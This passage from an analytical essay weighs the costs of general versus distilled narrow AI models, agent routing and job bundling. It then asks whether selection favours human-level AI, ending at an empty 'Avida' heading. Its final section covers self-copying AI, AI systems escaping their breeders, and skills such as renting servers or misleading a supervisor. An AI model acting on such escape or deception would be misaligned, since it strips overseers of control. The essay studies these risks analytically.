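narrow: N × (2,000,000 + 0.001q)

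At 10 million queries per task, each task costs $150,000 with the general model and $2.01 million with a narrow one. The general model saves $1.86 million per task, so it is cheaper overall if there are at least 54 tasks. At 100 million queries per task, it is cheaper if there are at least 96. Above about 217 million queries per task, narrow models are cheaper however many tasks there are. At a billion, for example, running the general model costs $10 million per task, while building and running a narrow one costs $3 million.

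Now add a third option. Developers can distil a narrow model from the general one for $500,000 per task, and it also runs at 0.1 cents per query. Once someone has trained the general model, the remaining costs per task are:

| Queries per task | Use the general model | Distil a narrow model from it | Build a narrow model from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $60,000 | $501,000 | $2,001,000 |
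| 10 million | $150,000 | $510,000 | $2,010,000 |
| 100 million | $1,050,000 | $600,000 | $2,100,000 |
| 1 billion | $10,050,000 | $1,500,000 | $3,000,000 |

Distilling costs $450,000 more up front than adapting the general model but saves 0.9 cents per query, so it is cheaper above 50 million queries per task. It is also $1.5 million cheaper than building from scratch, at any volume. With 67 or more tasks, the combined saving would justify training a general model for use only as a teacher.

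Fifty million queries is about 137,000 a day for a year. The distilled model may not last a year, because the task may change or a better general model may come out. If it lasts six months, reaching fifty million takes about 274,000 queries a day. Few tasks get that many queries, and the general model would handle all the others.

The example also leaves out how the developer recovers the $100 million. If the general model handles 10 billion queries, adding a cent to the price of each would be enough. But at 2 cents per query, customers save money by distilling once a task exceeds about 24 million queries, instead of 50 million. Each customer who distils stops paying towards the next general model. A general model could therefore have many narrow descendants and still earn too little to fund a successor. This may be one reason why companies such as OpenAI forbid customers from using model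 outputs to train competing models.

### What distillation costs

Research on distillation supports the idea that training a teacher model is worthwhile only if it will be shared. For *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation used computing power more efficiently than ordinary training if the teacher already existed or would have other uses. If there was no teacher yet and only one student was needed, training the student directly was better. Given enough data and computing power, ordinary training always did at least as well as distillation. A stronger teacher could even produce a worse student, because the student lacked the capacity to imitate it.

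These students were small general models trained on web text, so the results are more about size than narrowness. The same is true of the Apertus family of open models. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes distilling three smaller models from one with 8 billion parameters, using less than 12 per cent of the computing power used to train the larger model. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that distilling an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 622 processor-hours, compared with an estimated 1.2 million to train one from scratch. The 622 hours can't include training the teacher model.

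### Small models for agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, often by operating other software. Most agents send every step to one large general model. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that agents should use small models for most steps and large ones only where necessary. They count a model as small if it runs at a usable speed on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters.

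Belcak and colleagues mainly argue that an agent uses very little of what its model can do. At each step the agent's software needs one thing, such as a command to a booking system, in one exact format. A general model's ability to write in many formats doesn't help here and occasionally causes errors. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. Each step also produces an example of the job, and they suggest that developers log these examples, remove private data, sort them by type of task, and fine-tune or distil a small model for each type. As a rule of thumb, they say 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough.

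Belcak and colleagues estimate that small, specialised models could reliably handle about 60 per cent of the model calls in MetaGPT, an agent that imitates a software company, 40 per cent in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70 per cent in Cradle, which operates programs through their screens. They based these figures on their judgement of what each agent does, and didn't test them by swapping the models.

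They work at NVIDIA, and although they say the views are their own, the small models and software they recommend include several NVIDIA products. The company has since released a program for dividing work between models, as Shivam reports in *AI agents are changing how companies choose*. But it also sells the processors that run large models, so it would make money whichever side is right. Its commercial interest is a good reason to look for independent tests, and some appeared in 2026.

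Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, describes an example at a company whose software helps home-care agencies fill shifts. For each shift, a model decides whether to contact each of up to 1,000 carers. The company began with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano because it could change the model's behaviour by editing the instructions. An early version approved only 2 of 49 carers, and a one-line edit raised this to 40. Once the behaviour was stable, Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small general model, on 11,621 of the recorded decisions.

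The tuned model agreed with the recorded decisions 91 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano agreed with its own earlier decisions only 73 per cent of the time when Wang reran it on a sample. A professional scheduler, who didn't know which model had made which decision, preferred the tuned model's answer in 48 of 77 disagreements. Without tuning, Qwen3-8B produced unusable output in 23 per cent of cases, so a small model wasn't enough by itself. But the tuned model approved more of the carers the scheduler would have rejected, 27 per cent against 20.

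A thousand decisions cost $1.90 to $7.70 with GPT-5.4-nano and an estimated $0.19 to $0.38 with the tuned model. If tuning cost $20,000 in staff time and computing (an invented figure), the company would recover it after 3 to 13 million decisions, or roughly 2,700 to 13,000 shifts with 1,000 carers each. That is far below the 50 million queries in the worked example. But Wang's estimate assumes that the processor is always busy. At a tenth of that use, the tuned model would cost $1.90 to $3.80 per thousand decisions, and most of the saving could disappear. The tuned model hadn't yet replaced the original in daily use.

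Belcak and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A large provider can keep its processors busy by mixing requests from thousands of customers, whereas a specialist's processors may sit idle for much of the day. They think better scheduling software will help, but admit that the question isn't settled. Some companies may accept the extra cost for privacy. In a letter that NVIDIA published in July 2025, Alexei Novikov points out that many financial firms can't send customers' data to an outside provider.

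### Cost per call and cost per finished task

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tests Belcak and colleagues' approach on a working home-automation system. It separates five kinds of model call, from recognising what the user wants to writing code for new automations. A person judged the system on 46 real requests. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 handled every call, 40 requests succeeded and the bill was $2.47. When it handled only planning and code, and small models on a local machine did the rest, 39 succeeded and the bill was $0.70. When local models handled everything, 36 succeeded and there was no bill.

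The saving was large because an easy step had accounted for 81 per cent of the spending in an earlier test of Sonnet 5. To switch on a lamp, the model had to read a list of every device in the building. This was expensive because the list was long, but it wasn't difficult. Some small models still failed badly at this step. When the user asked for a device that the building didn't have, one model tried to operate something anyway in 87 per cent of cases.

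Kasnesis and colleagues count the local models as free, which leaves out the price of the machine that runs them. If the machine costs $4,000 and a household makes 50 requests a day, the saving of about 4 cents per request would take more than five years to pay for it. The local models were also ordinary general models without any tuning, so the experiment supports using small models for routine calls but doesn't show an advantage for narrow ones.

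A cheaper model can also cost more in the end if it fails more often. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, argue that we should compare the resources used per completed task. Suppose a small model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and a large one 99 per cent, and the small one uses a tenth of the energy per step. If every step has to be right, the small model completes a 20-step task on 36 per cent of attempts and the large one on 82 per cent. Counting the failed attempts, the small model's advantage falls from ten times to about four. The two use equal energy per completed task at a length of

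L = log(10) / log(0.99/0.95) ≈ 56 steps

and beyond that the large model uses less.

They tested this on 15 general models with up to 27 billion parameters, using two artificial tasks, including keeping a running total of an order. At 20 steps, a model with 3 billion parameters used a tenth as much energy per completed task as one with 27 billion. At 100 steps, one with 1.7 billion used almost four times as much as one with 8 billion. The crossover predicted by the formula fell within the observed range in 72 of 88 cases.

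Tuning might solve this problem for small models. If it raised the small model's success rate per step from 95 to 98 per cent, the crossover would move from 56 steps to about 227. But tuning doesn't always help. *System1-Arena* (2026) compares five models adapted for quick decisions with their corresponding language models. Three of the adapted models were more accurate on single decisions, but all five were less accurate on individual steps of agents' tasks, by 1 to 19 percentage points.

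Other tests show that price per token is a poor guide to total cost. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), GPT-5-nano had the lowest price per token but needed an average of 78 calls and 144 minutes per task, while DeepSeek-V3.2 needed 56 calls and 47 minutes. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), a larger model cost about 3 cents more per task and had a success rate 17 to 27 percentage points higher. Each additional success therefore cost about 10 to 19 cents, much less than paying a person to finish the job.

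Dividing a job among specialists can cause failures. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which replies directly to Belcak and colleagues, finds that models can perform worse when they have to cooperate on a problem, and argues that developers should train them to cooperate. A general model that does every step itself avoids this loss.

### Prices and routing

Real prices vary at least as much as those in the worked example. The table uses OpenAI's September 2026 prices for the two GPT-6 models, and the July price of GPT-5.6 Luna from Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The last column shows the price of a query with 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens.

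| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example query |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | 2 cents |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | 0.4 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | 0.044 cents |

Luna is about 45 times cheaper than Astra for this query, but it is also a general model. A company that wants cheap answers can therefore get most of the saving without building a narrow model. In the worked example, a general model at Luna's price would cost less than the narrow models at every volume. OpenAI claims that Astra needs fewer tokens and retries, and so costs less per task than its price suggests. OpenAI has an interest in saying this because it sells Astra, but the claim fits the evidence on failed attempts.

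Buyers can combine these models by routing requests between them. Some routers estimate how hard a request is and choose a model accordingly, while others try a cheap model first and switch to a stronger one if it fails. Pan Lingfei (2026), writing on Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenRouter's automatic router chose Google's cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about a third of the time and OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.5 about a tenth. The software company Palantir claims that its router cut computing costs by 97 per cent in one case by moving work from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 Nano. According to The Daily Upside's *‘Modelmaxxing’ Replaces ‘Tokenmaxxing’ for Firms Grappling With AI Costs*, 73 per cent of roughly 100 respondents to a survey in late 2025 were using or testing AI-driven routing.

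Most of these savings come from choosing a smaller general model, but routing also changes how companies select models. A company that buys one model for everything won't choose one that is excellent at one task and useless at the rest. With a router, a company can choose a model for each kind of request, so a specialist only has to be the best choice for its own task, and its failures elsewhere don't matter. Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, describes routing as turning models into interchangeable commodities.

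A router also records which requests are common and which models can handle them, and developers need this information before distilling a specialist. *RouteNLP* (2026) describes a financial company that was paying over $200,000 a month for language processing, although more than 70 per cent of its queries were routine. Its researchers combined routing with distillation aimed at particular kinds of query, which cut costs by 58 per cent in an eight-week pilot with about 5,000 queries a day. In their tests, targeted distillation saved more than twice as much as untargeted distillation with the same amount of data.

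### Sutton's bitter lesson

Many people in AI expect general methods to outperform specialised ones in the long run because of an argument by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use computation work best "by a large margin". Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but then progress stalled, and methods based on search and learning overtook these programs as computing became cheaper. In the 1970s, for example, programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost a speech-recognition competition to statistical programs that did far more calculation.

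But in Sutton's examples, general methods produced narrow systems: Deep Blue, and programs for Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If Sutton is right, laboratories will keep copying methods that improve with more computing power, but they could still use those methods to build a separate system for each task.

A shortage of data indirectly favours general systems. A chess program can always generate more games to learn from, but a developer with a huge budget for training a model on contract law would soon run out of contracts. The obvious way to spend the rest is to train on other text as well, which makes the model broader whether or not the developer wanted that.

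Suppose also that computing becomes cheaper, so that training and running the general model and running the narrow models all cost a tenth as much. Building a narrow model still costs $2 million, because most of that money pays people to collect data. At a billion queries per task, the general model then costs $1.05 million per task and the narrow one $2.1 million. This makes the general model cheaper from 10 tasks upward, whereas at the old computing prices it cost more at this volume however many tasks it covered.

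### Selection on base models and on deployed models

Costs can therefore lead selection to favour broad base models and narrower models for daily use, even when one is derived from the other. A laboratory deciding what to train next has reason to want a broad base model, because it can sell access to customers with many needs and use the same model to help train others. If a company runs a model millions of times a day, it has reason to want the cheapest one that does the job, since unused breadth wastes computing power.

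Public data on open models show much the same pattern. Gilestro (2026) notes in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that developers made most of the models on Hugging Face by fine-tuning, distilling or merging a few base models. As the previous section showed, we can't tell how many of these derivatives are really narrow. For example, Wang's shift-filling model probably kept many of Qwen3-8B's other abilities after tuning, since keeping them takes few resources at that size and nobody had any reason to remove them.

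Breadth in base models seems to be selected for, at least in part. If a base model could handle only contracts, developers couldn't cheaply turn it into a medical model, so its narrowness would directly reduce the number of models built from it.

Gilestro's work suggests another reason why general parent models remain useful. When each generation of models learns only from the outputs of the one before, rare abilities disappear first, just as rare surnames die out in a small village, and later generations can't recover them on their own. Adding real data slows this loss, and the effect depends on the number of real examples rather than their share of the total. In his simplified model, ten real examples per generation preserve about 95 per cent of the original diversity. But an ability that appears in one example out of 10,000 needs about 10,000 real examples per generation for a 63 per cent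 chance of appearing at least once. Developers who distilled specialists from other specialists would therefore tend to lose rare abilities, and would need a broad model or real data to recover them.

Gilestro also found that merging language models with different specialities could produce a model that outperformed all of them. Developers might one day build broader systems this way, although merging fails when the specialised models have learned conflicting conventions.

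### What would reverse this

Companies would have less reason to distil narrow models from general ones if general models became nearly free to run. Suppose running costs for both the general and the distilled model fell to a tenth of those in the worked example, while distillation still cost $500,000. The general model would still be ten times more expensive per query, but the saving would be only 0.09 cents, so distillation would be worthwhile only above 500 million queries per task. Companies would use the general model directly for almost everything. But people tend to use things more when they get cheaper, and ten times as many queries per task would cancel the effect. Narrow models would also keep an advantage where speed or battery life mattered more than money.

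Cheaper distillation would have the opposite effect. If general models could make specialists automatically for $1,000 each, while adapting the general model still cost $50,000, distillation would be cheaper at any volume. Nearly every repeated task would then have its own narrow model, and a general model would mostly handle new tasks and train narrow models to take them over.

The division would also weaken if developers could make good narrow models without a general parent, as they already can for chess and weather forecasting. In the worked example, a narrow model built from scratch would have to cost less than $500,000 to undercut a distilled one. If that became possible for most language tasks, a general model would no longer be valuable for training narrow ones, and developers would have to recover its cost from tasks too rare or too varied to justify a narrow model.

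## Does anything favour the human level in particular?

Costs give laboratories reasons to train broad base models but don't determine how good those models have to be. A broad system well below the human level could still spread if it were cheap enough to use for easy work. A broad system could also pass the human level at every task, or pass it at some and never reach it at others.

The human level could act as a threshold in selection if demand jumped once a system could replace a person, or as a ceiling if improvement beyond that level no longer made a system spread faster. People still do the selecting. Employers and other buyers choose which finished models to run, and laboratories choose which methods to reuse for the next base model.

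### Jobs that fit one person

Employers have arranged most work into jobs that one person can do. A bookkeeper reads invoices, chases late payers, notices the occasional fraud and explains the accounts to the owner. An employer who wants to replace the bookkeeper needs a system that does all of this to an acceptable standard.

Suppose a job has 20 independent steps, all necessary. As in Siraj and Barbati's energy comparison, a system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes the whole job only 36 per cent of the time. To complete it 90 per cent of the time, the system would need to get each step right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

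Suppose another system does 19 of the steps perfectly but can't do the last one. Its average over the 20 steps is also 95 per cent, yet it never completes the job. If it improved to 50 per cent on the last step, it would complete half the jobs, and more skill at the other 19 wouldn't raise that. So an employer who wants to replace a whole worker should prefer a system without serious gaps to one that excels at only some steps. This is probably the best argument that selection favours something like the human level.

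The 36 per cent figure holds only if nobody corrects mistakes. If the first system noticed every failed step and could retry it once, it would complete the job 95 per cent of the time. People notice and fix many of their own mistakes, so a system's ability to do the same may matter more than its accuracy on the first attempt.

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer based a model of production on this kind of multiplication. He named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better.

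A small invented example shows what this does to the threshold. A person divides the day equally among three tasks, the quality of each task equals the share of the day spent on it, and the value of the output is the three qualities multiplied together. Without a machine, that is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27. If a machine does one task with quality m, the person can spend half the day on each of the others, and the output is m/4. The machine is therefore worth using if m is above 4/27, or about 0.15. The same calculation gives the quality it needs to take over each further task:

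| Task the machine takes over | Quality it needs | Compared with the person's original quality |
|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.15 | 44% |
| Second | above 0.25 | 75% |
| Third | above 1.00 | 300% |

The machine can be less than half as good as the person at the first task and still raise output. For the last task, it has to compete with someone who now does nothing else all day. None of these thresholds is at the person's original level. (They leave out wages. An employer might accept a worse machine for the last task, because handing it over saves the whole salary.)

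### Redrawing the job

Employers can also change the job to suit the tools. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that a firm groups into jobs. Jobs with few steps let workers specialise, but work passes between people more often, and every hand-off takes time. Job boundaries are fixed in the short run, but the firm can redraw them around AI in the long run.

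One example is a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI can do the three middle steps in a row, with the data scientist checking only the report. Because the earlier steps aren't checked separately, it can be worth giving AI a step that the person does better.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that finding the data takes the data scientist five minutes, while checking any piece of AI work takes ten. AI finds the right data 90 per cent of the time and tries again when a check fails, so checking this step alone would take 11.1 minutes on average (10 ÷ 0.9), longer than finding the data by hand. But if AI already does the analysis and the report, with a success rate of 80 per cent, checks already take 12.5 minutes on average. Adding the data step to the chain lowers the success rate to 72 per cent and raises the checking time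 to 13.9 minutes, so the data scientist spends 1.4 more minutes on checking but saves the five minutes of finding the data.

Demirer and colleagues tested the model by combining lists of the tasks in each American occupation, ratings of which tasks suit AI, and 2025 data from Anthropic on what people used AI for. They found that the steps people gave to AI tended to be next to each other. People used AI for fewer of the suitable steps in occupations where those steps were scattered. When similar steps appeared in different occupations, people were also more likely to give them to AI where it did the neighbouring steps.

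This is good evidence that people don't wait for a system that can do the whole job. It is weaker evidence that firms are redesigning jobs, because it shows where AI fits into existing occupations, and a GPT model supplied the order of the steps. There are individual cases of redesign, such as the home-care company in Wang's study, which separated one decision from the scheduler's work and tuned a small model to make it. That model hadn't yet gone into daily use.

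Chains favour systems that can do several neighbouring steps, which requires more breadth than a single-purpose task but can require much less than a whole job. A firm could also build the chain from several narrow systems, if each could use the previous one's output.

Some jobs are harder to divide than others. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how costly it is to separate the tasks AI can do from the rest. According to Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, they conclude that AI will replace weakly bundled jobs, whose tasks are easier to separate, much sooner than strongly bundled ones. Radiology may be a strong bundle, since radiologists not only read scans but also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide difficult cases. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace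 radiologists, but according to Princeton's summary of a talk on this research, radiology is still among the best-paid specialties and is hiring at record rates.

A narrow image-reading program can still spread as a tool for radiologists. Only a system meant to replace them gains much from matching their full range of tasks. Job bundles therefore favour human-level AI most where employers can't easily divide the work, and this pressure may weaken elsewhere as employers reorganise jobs. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds in theory that AI can change job boundaries without automating any task, by reducing how much context gets lost. The tasks that a replacement would have to perform may therefore change before anyone builds it.

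### Data and tests that come from people

Language models learn mostly from what people have written. Training a model only to predict human text does not directly reward writing better than people do, so one might expect its abilities to level off near theirs.

Even a model trained to imitate people can somewhat outperform them. In 2024, researchers trained a transformer on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, and it reached a rating of about 1500. Weak players make different mistakes from one another, so a model that picks the most likely move avoids many of them.

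Developers can remove the ceiling when they can score results without a human example. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from human games before it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A year later, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, beat that version by 100 games to 0. Human data probably pulls AI toward the human level most strongly in work such as essays and personal advice, where the only available score is somebody's opinion.

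Laboratories also compare AI with people when they test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes giving the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The results would show what percentage of the sample a system beats in each of ten areas, such as reasoning, attention and social understanding. The paper illustrates this with invented profiles and doesn't score any real systems.

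If laboratories chose models this way, they would have a reason to fix weak areas, since a system below the median in even one area would stand out. They would have less reason to improve strong areas, because a system that beats everyone in the sample would score the same as one a thousand times better.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, has a similar limit. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* explains that the score depends on the square of the system's efficiency relative to a person's. If a person needs 10 moves, a system that needs 20 gets 25 per cent and one that needs 100 gets 1 per cent. A system that needs 5 still can't score above the human level, so developers who selected models by this test alone would have no reason to go beyond that level. In practice, once several models get nearly full marks, the test no longer helps developers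 choose between them, and laboratories need a harder one.

### Chess programs didn't stop

Chess programs passed the human level without pausing there. Belle reached the level of a human master in 1983, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a commercial program, beat a later champion, Vladimir Kramnik, without losing a game. Programs have kept improving, and the best now play far better than any human.

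The volunteers who develop the chess program Stockfish test a proposed change by having the new version play thousands of games against the old one, and they keep the change if the new version does better. The test doesn't involve human players, so selection works the same way before and after the program overtakes them.

Selection can produce human-level chess programs when people want them. In 2020, researchers released Maia, a set of chess programs that predict the moves human players of a given strength would make, including their mistakes. Anyone who wants a realistic practice partner has a reason to choose Maia over Stockfish. Companies may likewise want video game characters that players can beat. But these systems are narrow, and most buyers of a coding assistant would prefer one that never made human mistakes.

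Abilities that are harder to score may improve less smoothly. But when a buyer's criterion doesn't refer to people, the human level has no special importance. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry go further and call AGI an arbitrary threshold.

### An uneven profile

General systems have not approached the human level evenly. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which mental abilities tend to vary together in people. They split general intelligence into ten abilities worth 10 points each, so 100 would mean AGI:

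| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. An assistant with that gap can answer an accounting question but can't remember by itself that the client asked on Monday for a different layout. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points would still be severely limited without long-term memory, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

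The total is the sum of the ability scores, whereas success at the job with 20 steps depends on their product. A total of 57 is a reasonable summary for a buyer with many separate tasks, who can use GPT-5 for some and people for the rest. For an employer whose job needs every ability on the list, the zero matters more than the other nine scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the same point about the definition of AGI, which the 2025 systems don't meet because it requires them to match an educated adult across the whole profile.

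Developers can sometimes work around a missing ability. They can put an entire codebase in the prompt so that the model doesn't have to remember it, or connect the model to a search engine to reduce false statements. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because they can hide the missing ability, and argue that long prompts are expensive and don't scale to work that builds up over weeks. But if the job gets done, the buyer has little reason to care how. If the workarounds are good enough, selection might never produce a system with a human-like memory.

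The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was uneven too. Reasoning gained seven points, and mathematics and hearing gained six each, while speed and both kinds of long-term memory gained nothing. We can't tell from these results alone whether buyers cared less about memory or whether it was harder to build. The results cover two models from one company, and Hendrycks and colleagues, who weight the abilities equally, say others could reasonably choose different weights.

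Later models don't seem to have comparable published scores. In August 2026 the project page for Hendrycks and colleagues' work still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) also relies on the original table. But when another test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026, eWeek reported that every leading model scored below 1 per cent, while human testers solved every game.

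A profile also depends partly on the software around a model. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, tools included, although they admit this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Buyers usually choose the model and its software together, so the whole system's score is more relevant for predicting what they will buy.

### LeCun and Hassabis

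In December 2025 LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His example was chess, which he thinks people play badly because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory.

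Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he argued that the brain is general because, like an idealised computer, it could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly, since their brains evolved for hunting and gathering.

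LeCun repeated his side of the argument in a paper on specialisation that he wrote with Goldfeder and colleagues. They deny that they confused general with universal intelligence, and claim that people have neither. Even if the brain could compute anything given unlimited resources, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Much of this is a dispute about the word "general". LeCun and Hassabis both accept that people can learn many kinds of tasks and that computers beat them at chess. LeCun doesn't call human intelligence general, because so many possible tasks remain out of its reach, while Hassabis does, because its range is so wide. Under the definition used here, people count as general even though they are bad at chess. The two also seem closer on current technology than their argument suggests. Fortune (2026) reported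 from Davos in January that both said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis is still the more optimistic, and said later in the year that AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder.

Buyers care about what a system can learn at a price they can afford, so Hassabis's appeal to unlimited time and memory has little bearing on selection. Given unlimited time and memory, even a home computer from 1982 could compute anything a modern one can. His point about inventing chess is more relevant, because it suggests that abilities which evolved for one way of life can transfer to very different tasks. If that is also true of AI, a developer who trains a system for today's jobs may get one that can learn future jobs too, and general systems would spread even if nobody had asked for them.

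LeCun's claim matters more for the human level. If human abilities reflect what our ancestors needed to survive, there is no obvious reason why AI systems, which are shaped by their training data and buyers, should end up with the same strengths and weaknesses as people. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is easier than walking for computers but harder for people. If AI systems keep their current abilities and gradually acquire the ones they lack, then by the time one matches people at the last of these, it will long since have passed them at arithmetic, chess and much else. It could then meet the definition of human level without ever having had a person's mix of strengths and weaknesses.

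## What would be selected if AI systems copied themselves?

In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems copy themselves, and the kinds that leave the most copies become common whether or not anyone wants them. This differs from a market, where even buyers who don't care about the human level choose AI systems by some criterion. No population of AI systems is known to reproduce this way yet, so the best evidence comes from simpler things that multiply without anyone choosing which ones to copy, such as RNA molecules, programs in simulations and computer worms.

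### Evolvable AI

The evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels think such a population may soon exist. The abstract of their PNAS paper, reprinted by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Such evolution requires much the same ingredients as Lewontin's conditions, and developers already combine them under supervision. The Brighter Side of News' summary of the paper, *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, mentions Promptbreeder, which improves a language model's instructions by repeated variation and selection. Another program, AutoML-Zero, evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning.

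The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to self-copying. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests whether the new agent can do anything useful. Some of the changes make the agents better at modifying code, including their own. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see this as a small step towards an ecosystem. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry objects that this is still breeding, because people chose the two sets of coding problems used as tests. He is right by the definitions used here. But an agent that codes better may also be better at copying and altering itself, so breeders who only want good software could select for the skills that self-copying needs.

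Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that AGI may be a less important milestone than the point at which AI systems are complex enough to evolve further complexity, which could come sooner. An evolving system doesn't have to be clever to do harm. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that physical robots could do significant harm with the intelligence of an animal, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do.

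This is a good reason not to wait for AGI before worrying about self-copying. But the same examples suggest that self-copying systems might never reach the human level. Rabies, for instance, spreads well with only five genes, and intelligence wouldn't help it spread.

### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect that while people still do the selecting, they will select for cognitive capacity. The three think this makes domestication a misleading comparison. Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for bigger cobs, and neither trait helps the cow or the maize escape. Intelligence might help an AI system escape, so people who select for it could gradually lose control of what they are breeding.

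Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess programs for cognitive capacity for decades without making them harder to control. So better performance doesn't always make a system more dangerous. But chess programs are narrow, and skill at chess doesn't help a program rent a server or mislead a supervisor. A general system that gets better at programming and at predicting people is improving skills that would be useful outside its owner's control. Boudry's example is therefore much more reassuring about narrow systems than about general ones. He also argues that, for both kinds of system, being able to escape is different from trying to. He thinks a drive for dominance would have to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

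### Spiegelman's RNA

In 1967 Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues tested what happens to RNA when all it has to do is multiply. They put RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in a tube with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of building blocks. After a short time they moved a little of the mixture to a fresh tube. They did this 74 times, allowing less and less time for copying. Molecules that were copied faster made up more of each sample, without anyone inspecting or choosing them.

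By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length and was multiplying faster. A virus needs genes for a protein coat and for part of the copying enzyme, but in the tube there was nothing to infect and the experimenters supplied the enzyme, so those genes only slowed copying. If copying time is proportional to length, a molecule with 17 per cent of the original length can double almost six times while the original doubles once, so one copy becomes about 59 instead of 2.

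### Tierra

The ecologist Tom Ray got a similar result with computer programs around 1990. He wrote an 80-instruction program that could copy itself and released it into Tierra, a simulated computer, where its descendants competed for memory and processing time. Random errors altered the copies. When memory filled up, Tierra deleted programs, usually starting with the oldest and those that made the most errors.

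Parasitic programs 45 instructions long soon evolved. They had lost the code for copying and ran their neighbours' code instead, so they had much less to copy. They couldn't multiply alone, so they became rarer whenever their hosts did. According to The Brighter Side of News, some hosts then evolved resistance, other programs began exploiting the parasites, and cooperative programs appeared, which cheats then exploited.

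Some of these programs were ingenious, but only at copying themselves, exploiting other copiers or resisting them. One copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, a technique human programmers also use. Ray's system also produced a self-sufficient program of 22 instructions that copied itself in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor.

Whether short programs had an advantage depended on how Ray allocated processing time. If every program got the same amount, short ones copied themselves more often. If the amount was proportional to length, a long program could finish copying itself as soon as a short one. If it rose faster than length, selection favoured long programs. The equivalent question for AI is whether a system that is ten times larger can get at least ten times the resources.

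### Avida

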